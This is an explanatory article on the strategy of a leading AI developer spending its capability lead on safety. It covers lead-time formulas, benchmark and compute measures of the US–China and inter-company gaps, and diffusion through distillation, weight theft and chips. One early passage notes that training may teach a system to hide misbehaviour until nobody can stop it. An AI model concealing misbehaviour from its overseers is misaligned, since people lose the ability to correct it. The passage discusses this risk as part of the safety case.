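# Spending a capability lead on safety before deploying advanced AI

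## What it means to spend a lead on safety

Spending a lead on safety is a strategy for developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which the leading developer slows or stops work on more capable systems and uses the time to test and repair the systems it already has. Its rivals close the gap in the meantime. The developer needs a clear lead to do this, because if it were level with its rivals, the delay would put it behind any rival that skipped the checks.

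The delay is a defence against misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Developers shape a modern system's goals by training it, rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, rather than by writing the goals in line by line. This training can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Penalties meant to teach a system to behave well may instead teach it to hide its misbehaviour until nobody can stop it, and the two outcomes can look alike from outside. Developers need time to tell them apart and to fix any problems they find.

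Developers can do some of this work in advance, though perhaps not all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that some safeguards might depend on the particulars of a system, so engineers could install them only after building the rest of it. He imagined a control method that needs six more months of work after the AI is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that stops to do that work may be overtaken by a less careful one.

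A developer's capability lead is how far it is ahead of a given rival, in capability or in time. Lead time is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A follower is any developer or country behind the leader that could catch up. The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance that results from building a system safely rather than carelessly. Spending the lead, or burning it, means giving up some lead time to build the system safely.

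Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes on this subject in his own name, distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race. A developer burns a lead by slowing down without falling behind, and drops out by slowing down even though it knows it will fall behind. It might drop out because it finds the risk unacceptable, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. One advantage of burning a lead is that a cautious developer can do it without anyone else's agreement. The drawback, according to Carlsmith, is that the developer can slow down only until its lead is gone.

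The leader can be a company or a country. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats it as a country. He expects the country that leads in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to outclass older militaries within years. The time available for safety depends on which kind of leader is meant. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, and both are well over eight months ahead of anyone abroad. The company on its own has three months to spend, while a government able to hold back every developer on its territory has at least eight.

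How long a leader can safely spend on checks depends on the least careful developer able to catch up, which may not be the nearest one. If the second-placed developer would stop to run the same checks when it reached the same point, its arrival would do little to make the world less safe, though the leader might lose sales. Bostrom argued that a large enough pool of competitors would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The time available therefore tends to shrink as more developers come within reach of the frontier. A leader also has to guess how careful its rivals are, and a rival that is careful today may become less so once it sees a chance to take the lead.

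### The time budget

How long a lead lasts depends on how hard the leader brakes. Suppose leader and follower would advance at the same speed if neither held back, and safety work slows the leader by a fraction *t* of that speed. Each month the follower gains *t* months of ground. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts

*L* / *t* months.

A developer with a six-month lead can stop completely (*t* = 1) for 6 months before the follower catches up, or slow down by 25% (*t* = 0.25) for 24 months. Over those 24 months, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress and the follower makes 24, which closes the six-month gap.

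In both cases the leader forgoes six months of progress, because *t* multiplied by *L*/*t* is always *L*. It chooses only how to spread that loss over time. A full stop gives researchers one fixed system to study. A slowdown gives them four times as much calendar time, which suits work that extra staff cannot speed up, but the systems they are studying grow more capable in the meantime. The variable *t* measures lost speed, not the share of researchers reassigned. A company that moved a quarter of its researchers to safety might slow by much less than a quarter, or by more if those were its best people.

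If the leader slows down without stopping, a faster follower catches up sooner, and the gentlest slowdowns lose the most time. Let *g* be the follower's speed as a multiple of the leader's full speed. The follower starts behind by *gL* months of the leader's full-speed progress and gains *g* − 1 + *t* of them every month, so the lead lasts *gL* / (*g* − 1 + *t*) months. A full stop still lasts six months, since lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. But the 25% slowdown lasts 15 months instead of 24 if the follower is 25% faster. That leader would lose its lead after 30 months even if it never slowed down.

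A prudent leader will plan to keep some of its lead in reserve, because it may have misjudged the gap or may still want to be ahead when the safety work ends. If it reserves *R* months, *L* − *R* replaces *L* in either formula. The table gives the months available from a six-month lead.

| Follower's speed and leader's reserve | Full stop | 50% slowdown | 25% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, no reserve | 6 | 12 | 24 |
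| Same speed, 2 months in reserve | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 25% faster, no reserve | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 25% faster, 2 months in reserve | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10% slower, no reserve | 6 | 13.5 | 36 |

The last row implies that a leader whose follower is 10% slower could give up 10% of its own speed indefinitely without losing its place. However, misjudging the lead causes larger timing errors in longer plans. If a lead estimated at six months is actually four, a full stop ends two months early and a 25% slowdown ends eight months early.

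All of this assumes that both sides progress at steady speeds. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that do the same, would break that assumption, because either side might accelerate sharply partway through. A month of lead time might then allow far more research than it does now, and a follower might need only that month to close a gap that once took a year.

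### Where the idea came from

Bostrom set out most of the ideas behind this strategy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its pages on collaboration, summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, describe a "race dynamic" in which projects on all sides sacrifice safety for a greater chance of winning. A project that knows it is ahead is under less pressure to do this because it has some margin for precautions.

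The book also contains an early worked example of using a lead, based on whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. Bostrom supposes that one group is six months ahead in this technology, and that its first emulations are patient, cooperative and concerned with safety. If they ran 100,000 times faster than a living brain, they could spend 50,000 subjective years on the problem of controlling AI before a competitor's emulations appeared. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, makes the more modest claim that emulations would extend the frontrunner's lead and might let it develop AI with little disturbance from others. The figures in Bostrom's example are fanciful, but the reasoning applies to any AI system that can do research, because fast digital workers could do a great deal of work during a short lead.

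In the 2017 paper, Bostrom added that a leader can give up performance as well as time for safety. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race could not use it and stay competitive. A frontrunner with a large enough lead could use it, at least temporarily, until somebody found a safe design without the slowdown or the frontrunner secured enough coordination to keep more dangerous designs out of use.

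These costs are known as the alignment tax. In a 2020 talk, summarised in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of dealing with it. People can try to get the tax paid, by persuading individual developers to bear it or helping groups of them to coordinate, or they can try to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align and making existing methods more alignable. A developer that spends its lead on safety pays the tax without waiting for coordination, and reducing the tax lets the same lead cover more of the safety work needed.

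The size of the alignment tax determines whether the strategy is easy, hard or hopeless. markovial and Dakara, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical research, describe the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one and a lead is hardly necessary. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, and no lead is long enough. They expect the actual tax to fall in between.

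In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, compared two projects building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The projects have similar ideas and computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed for debate that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% longer, or about two years more. A project that takes 50% longer moves at two-thirds speed, so *t* is one-third and a six-month lead lasts 18 months. The careful leader would then finish before a careless follower only if a careless team starting from the leader's current position would finish within a year.

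Yudkowsky's figure is a proposition for readers to vote on and is not based on measurement, and the idea of a trade-off between safety and capability has had critics from the start. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the two are so easily separated. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, and that systems that work closely with people over long periods might have to be safe in order to be useful. To the extent that he is right, commercial pressure will get some of the safety work done, and the lead has to cover only the rest. The rest may still be the most demanding part, because a product can behave well enough to sell and still fall well short of one that its makers could trust with real power.

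In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers everybody. He argued that cautious developers have to move slowly enough not to cause a disaster themselves, yet fast enough that other people's AI systems cannot overpower them. If they abstained, he thought, incautious developers would probably end up with the more powerful systems. He therefore wanted cautious developers to stay ahead, holding back systems that might be dangerous and deploying safe ones with some urgency, in part to help contain what less careful rivals build. Even assuming that safety adds only about 10% to the effort, he found the outlook nerve-wracking because many developers might not make that extra effort.

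Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. It finds that, for many settings of its models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### What has to be true for it to work

The strategy works only if the leader has a real lead and is willing to spend it, there is useful safety work to do in that time, and the follower does not catch up sooner than expected.

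A developer can spend a lead on safety only if it is ahead of its least careful competitor in the capabilities that make AI dangerous. A lead in popular products may have little to do with this. The developer also has to know it is ahead, or it won't spend the lead. Bostrom gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one.

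A developer with a lead may still be unwilling to spend it on safety, because the lead is also worth money and power, and because the developer can always find a reason to save it for a more dangerous moment later. Carlsmith adds that if every developer races ahead, even to gain a lead it can spend on safety, the leader may not have much of a lead to spend.

People who agree about almost everything else in this field disagree about how much safety a month of lead time produces, a quantity that *L*/*t* leaves out. If a month produces almost none, a longer lead only postpones the same risk. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) answers no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* It argues that present techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that engineers lack the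 scientific understanding to change this. Solving such a problem would normally take a great deal of trial and error, and here there is no room for error. On that view, a six-month lead adds very little safety. Carlsmith thinks a serious attempt at technical safety is worth making even if alignment proves difficult, and that time matters even when AI systems do most of the research themselves.

A leader that is willing to slow down and has useful safety work to do can still lose its lead sooner than planned. Thieves might copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and erase months of advantage in a day. A rival might find a better method, or the leader might have overestimated its lead at the start. If a rival catches up 12 months into a 24-month slowdown, the leader has done half of its safety work and must either finish the rest while falling behind or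 abandon it.

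## How the size of a lead is measured

A leader that plans to stop for six months needs to know that it is six months ahead, and nobody can yet measure a lead that precisely. Most analysts compare scores on standard tests. They either look up how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, or convert the difference between the two scores into months. Some compare computing power instead, because it affects how fast each side can advance, and others try to account for models that developers have built but not released. In late 2026, these methods mostly put the top American companies within weeks of one another, and the United States four to nine months ahead of China.

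### Turning points into months

AI models improve so quickly that any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell the best of them apart. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time, using the overlap between the benchmarks that different models have taken. Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In theory, a ten-point gap represents the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

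A gap in points becomes a gap in time when one divides it by the speed of the frontier, the best score that any model has reached:

months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and the best model from any other developer scored 165. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was 15 points a year. The two-point gap therefore equals a lead of 1.7 months at the lower rate, or 1.6 months at the higher one.

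The choice of speed makes little difference here, but errors in the scores matter a great deal. Epoch publishes a 90% interval for most models, and for the leading models of mid-2026 it extends about 3 points either side of the score. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, equivalent to 3.6 months. OpenAI might then have been more than five months ahead in September, or almost two months behind. The errors may partly cancel, because Epoch fits all the scores together and uses many of the same tests for different models, but the range would have to be less than half as wide to rule out a tie.

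By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with GPT-6 Astra for the top spot, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If the top score was still 167, Google was less than a month behind.

First place on Epoch's index changed hands six times in two years. Thirteen models raised the record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten of them from OpenAI. Google took the lead on 31 March 2025 and lost it after 16 days, then took it again that November and lost it after 23. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, and OpenAI regained it in September with Astra. OpenAI's earlier periods in first place each lasted about six or seven months, but it was not six months ahead of its rivals during them. On 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex raised the record to 156.2, Anthropic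 released a model that scored 155.0, a gap equivalent to about a month.

All three companies then released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Epoch's October scores predate these models, but Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models on its own index, soon scored some of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, ranked third with 61.

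That four-point gap cannot go into the formula above, because a point on this index is not an ECI point. The latest records don't give a usable speed for the index either, because records come in jumps and the conversion needs a trend over many releases. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the top score on 28 October as 59, so the top score rose six points in under two weeks. If that rate were treated as the trend, Neon would be eight days behind.

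### Looking up the date

A follower's lag can also be calculated from release dates. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI score of 157.3. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. In this case, the points method gives the same result. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below the best American model at the time, which is 4.4 months at 14 points a year.

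The uncertainty is again large. If Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, an American model would have matched it in December 2025 and the lag would be 7.1 months. If its true score were at the top, the lag would be 2.8 months. The two methods can also give different results. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1 had become the first American model to score as high, but o1 scored 3 points higher than R1, a gap equivalent to two and a half months.

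The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 appeared, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the American frontier had passed its score 7.1 months earlier. Kimi K3's release cut the lag to 4.4 months. Measuring only on days when the follower releases a model captures the lag at its smallest. Averaging over a longer period avoids this, and Epoch's average puts Chinese models about seven months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026).

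Researchers have applied the same method to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates may understate the lag. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

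### What an average score leaves out

A combined index is an average, and its makers choose what goes into it. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice within a week, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the gap fell from five points to two and then to zero. Neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had dropped a science test that the best models had almost mastered and added tests of command-line software work and workflow automation, both of which suited Astra. It had also raised the share of secret questions from 20% to 45%, so that developers could not train their models on the answers. The new index may well be better, but a developer that had planned around a five-point lead would have lost it because the index changed.

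The size of a lead also depends on which of the rival's models is used for comparison. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it nearly five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it identified as the best model from any other developer. Epoch's index also includes the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro. By Epoch's scores, Fable 5 was more than three months ahead of GPT-5.5 but only about three weeks ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

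A model can lead on average but trail at particular kinds of work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October 2026, yet scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test of long office projects. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, describes a lead as the set of tasks that a given user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. By that definition, both countries have a lead. For example, someone who wants to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission may find that only a Chinese open-weight model will do.

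Public scores are least reliable for the capabilities that matter most to safety, because developers restrict those capabilities. The research company SemiAnalysis tested models on 206 difficult tasks in fields that included programming, law, biology and cybersecurity. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Carbon second with 10.9% and Astra third with 9.6%. When SemiAnalysis left out the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, Astra moved into first place. This is partly because some models refuse requests in these fields, and a refusal lowers the score just as a failure does. An evaluator who sees only the final score may therefore mistake a model with strong safeguards for a less capable one.

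A similar problem affected Fable 5, which routes some sensitive requests to an older and weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. Outside evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, indicates what each side could build rather than what it has built. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

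Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the advantage. Applying that rule to other published ratios gives very different leads. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the China analyst Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, which would imply a lead of 9 months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to 1 that would imply a lead of 15 months. Wang's figure compares whole countries, while IFP's compares the leading developers. The Huawei comparison covers one year's output from two companies, and it omits both the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves and the foreign chips Chinese developers use.

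Even an accurate ratio would not account for how well each side uses its chips, how many it needs to serve customers rather than train new models, or what followers learn from the leader. IFP estimates that distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs, cuts China's 13-month lag by about half. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the average lag in Epoch's scores, though the evidence on distillation is thin.

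People also point to other resources as signs that China is about to catch up. Zilan Qian examines several, including electricity, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Qian thinks Americans' beliefs about the size of their lead depend more on anxiety about losing a race than on benchmarks.

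### Models that nobody outside has seen

Developers have their best models for weeks or months before the public does. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It released Claude Fable 5, which it describes as a model of the same class made safe for general use, to the public on 9 June. An analyst who relied on public release dates would have dated that level of capability at least two months too late.

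Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October 2026, and it immediately ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. According to TecAdmin's dates, Anthropic released the higher-scoring Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Carbon's general release followed a day later. Google therefore led the index for twelve days if the lead is counted from Carbon's limited release, but never led it if only publicly available models count.

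ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The figure is the author's personal estimate. Outsiders can't make even this rough correction when comparing two American companies. If both hold a model back for two months, the public gap between them is about right, but if one waits two months and the other six, the company that appears to be behind may be ahead.

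A developer knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals', which also affects how developers bargain with one another. Its private measurements are of limited help. For example, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, but its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's public ones because too few results link the two datasets (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

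Published estimates of the American lead over China differ partly because they count different things:

| Date | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | At least several months | Top models of each country, according to Anthropic |
| July 2026 | 4.4 months | Kimi K3 against the first American model to match it, from Epoch AI's scores |
| November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Leading developers of each country, according to Freedom Frequency |
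| December 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch's average for public models, as ChinaTalk reports it |
| December 2026 | About 9 months | The same average plus two months for unreleased American models, according to ChinaTalk |

### Why months and capability come apart

A lead of a given number of months is a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Epoch AI reports frontier progress of 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for models without that ability. A seven-month lead is 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8.2 points at the faster one.

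The testing organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. If that relationship still holds, a model seven months ahead could once handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its follower could, and can now handle tasks about three times as long.

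Acceleration also makes the lag that analysts measure differ from the lead time that a leader can spend. The measured lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. Lead time has to be forecast, because it is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. The two are equal only if the follower makes that progress as fast as the leader did.

Suppose a leader is two points ahead and both sides advance at 14 points a year, so the follower needs 1.7 months to reach the leader's current level. The leader then doubles its speed by using AI researchers. Six months later it is nine points ahead, and the follower, still at its old speed, needs 7.7 months to reach that level. If the follower now obtains equally good AI researchers and doubles its own speed, it needs only 3.9 months. This halves the leader's lead in time, even though its models are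 no worse than before.

Anthropic expects the gap to widen because a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and it expects AI systems that do research to strengthen this effect. That depends on followers not having access to those systems. A company that sells access to its best model, or has the weights stolen, enables its rivals to speed up too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes legal limits on this kind of acceleration to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such limits worked, they would also make a measured lead a better guide to the time available.

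### From a measured gap to a safety margin

How long a leader can slow down depends on which rival it measures its lead against. An American company has almost no lead over the next American company, but it can slow down for longer if it trusts the companies close behind it to run the same checks. Amodei limits a slowdown by democracies acting together to the length of their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, in a passage Qian quotes from Amodei's first essay on pacing.

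The measurement also has to focus on the capability that makes AI dangerous. A government worried about automated cyberattacks learns little from an average that includes legal research and spreadsheets. The lags of four to seven months on cyber tests are a better starting point, provided the evaluators distinguished a model's refusals from its failures. Different dangers may call for different margins, since a follower can be close behind in hacking and much further behind in biology.

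Unreleased models might add a month or two to the lead, but only if the leader knows that its rivals are not holding back models of their own. The leader may already use some of that time for testing before release, which would leave less for additional safety work.

The lead should be estimated as a range, and a cautious leader will plan on the low end. Suppose the American government estimates its lead at between four and nine months and slows its developers by 25%. If China keeps to its old speed, the slowdown could last between 16 and 36 months by the formula *L* / *t*. If the government commits to 36 months and the lead turns out to be four, China will draw level with 20 months of the plan still to run. The government would do better to plan for 16 months and extend the slowdown if later measurements are favorable.

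## How leads shrink, and what is done to protect them

Followers catch up partly through their own work and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, models and capabilities. The balance between the two determines how much of its lead the leader loses by pausing. A self-sufficient rival keeps advancing during a pause, but one that depends on the leader's results will eventually slow down too.

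American developers can't keep many secrets from one another for long, because their staff move between companies and they sell access to their models. As of 2026, the best-documented ways Chinese developers narrow the American lead are training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and using American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad.

### Papers, people and stolen files

Published research spreads ideas to everyone at once. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it. Followers who read a paper can skip the failed experiments that preceded it, but they still need data, skilled engineers and chips to turn the idea into a competitive model.

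Even a leader that publishes nothing helps its followers when it shows that a new method works, because they then know where to focus their effort. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a description of the training method. It is hard to say how much the demonstration alone sped DeepSeek up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing the hidden reasoning.

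Employees who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, including which approaches their old company tried and dropped. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so an engineer can leave for a rival within days. What they know soon goes out of date, but it can still help the rival when the top companies are only weeks apart.

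Some people also take files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A rival can use stolen weights sooner than stolen methods, because the weights work as soon as it has enough chips to run them. Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. A thief who takes only the weights doesn't learn how to build the next model, although a good enough stolen model could help with that.

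### The distillation allegations

Distillation requires only a way to ask the stronger model a very large number of questions, so no files need to be stolen. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

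Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a completed response, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. MiniMax was still training its new model when Anthropic noticed its requests to Claude. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

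In September, Anthropic made larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused Alibaba of the biggest campaign Anthropic had seen, in which a fixed instruction in every request made Claude set out its reasoning before answering. It also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's replies as its own. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the volumes for each company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that MiniMax was accused of reselling access to American models through a shell company.

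| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of reselling access |

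The jump between the two reports may partly reflect better detection. Both reports rest on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check. Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February campaigns from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that saw the same activity. Some of those details led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Records like these may identify who sent the requests, but they don't measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

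Other American organisations have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had been mining American models systematically since 2024. These statements support the charge, but OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies, and the agencies may have relied partly on the same company records.

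None of the three companies named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Moonshot, which had released Kimi K3 a week earlier, told a Chinese newspaper that the model's gains came from changes to its architecture. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only 37 days when K3 came out, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

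China's government rejected the charge too. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). However, an American official told Reuters that at private meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

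### How much distillation helps

Lambert estimated how useful the exchanges alleged in February would be for training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 negligible. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, contained 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable. The two companies' alleged exchanges were therefore enough to improve a model noticeably. At the same rate, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though some of that use was for Alibaba's own engineering and research.

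Interconnects also explains that the volume of distilled data is a crude guide to its benefit. Researchers have often found that a student model gets worse after training on a particular teacher's answers. Distillation also helps less with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, because the model has to generate its own attempts, and this takes most of the computing. Lambert concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor in what these companies can do, and he doubts that anyone can easily express its effect as a number of months.

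That is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation cuts China's lag by about half. The best evidence for deciding between the two views comes from unnamed people familiar with the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot. They told Reuters in late November that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards.

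The newsletter Interconnected expects such setbacks to be temporary. It argues that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for training data, and that independent developers would suffer more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. An American leader estimating how long it can slow down should therefore look at the most self-sufficient Chinese developer, which may not have the best model today.

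### Access to chips

Chips add to a follower's independent progress by letting it train larger models. They also make distillation more useful, because the follower needs chips to train on the answers it collects. American law restricts the sale of the best chips to China, but until November 2026 it did not generally stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries.

Anthropic's *2028* paper collects much of the public evidence on this. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally have imported into China.

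Gaining or losing chips affects a follower's models more slowly than gaining or losing the ability to distill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), distinguishes pretraining, the long and expensive stage that builds a model's basic abilities, from the post-training that refines them. Distillation is used mostly in post-training, so a crackdown on it affects the next update. Losing computing power affects the large pretraining runs needed for a new flagship model that may be a year away.

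### When slowing down costs little

The formula *L* / *t* assumes that a follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. If some of its progress comes from the leader, that part slows as well. Suppose the two start at equal speed and a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on new work by the leader. When the leader gives up a fraction *t* of its speed, the follower loses *d* × *t* of its own and gains only (1 − *d*)*t* months of ground each month. The lead then lasts

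*L* / ((1 − *d*)*t*) months.

For a six-month lead, this gives the following times.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Full stop | 25% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 24 months |
| Half | 12 months | 48 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 120 months |

These figures are too generous, because a follower can keep learning from what the leader has already released. A follower that copied everything the leader did, six months late, would still have six months of work to copy when the leader stopped. It would continue at full speed until it caught up, then stop too. The leader would lose its lead as fast as it would to an independent rival, but would not be overtaken. If a fifth of the follower's progress were its own, then after catching up it would pull ahead at about a fifth of its old speed.

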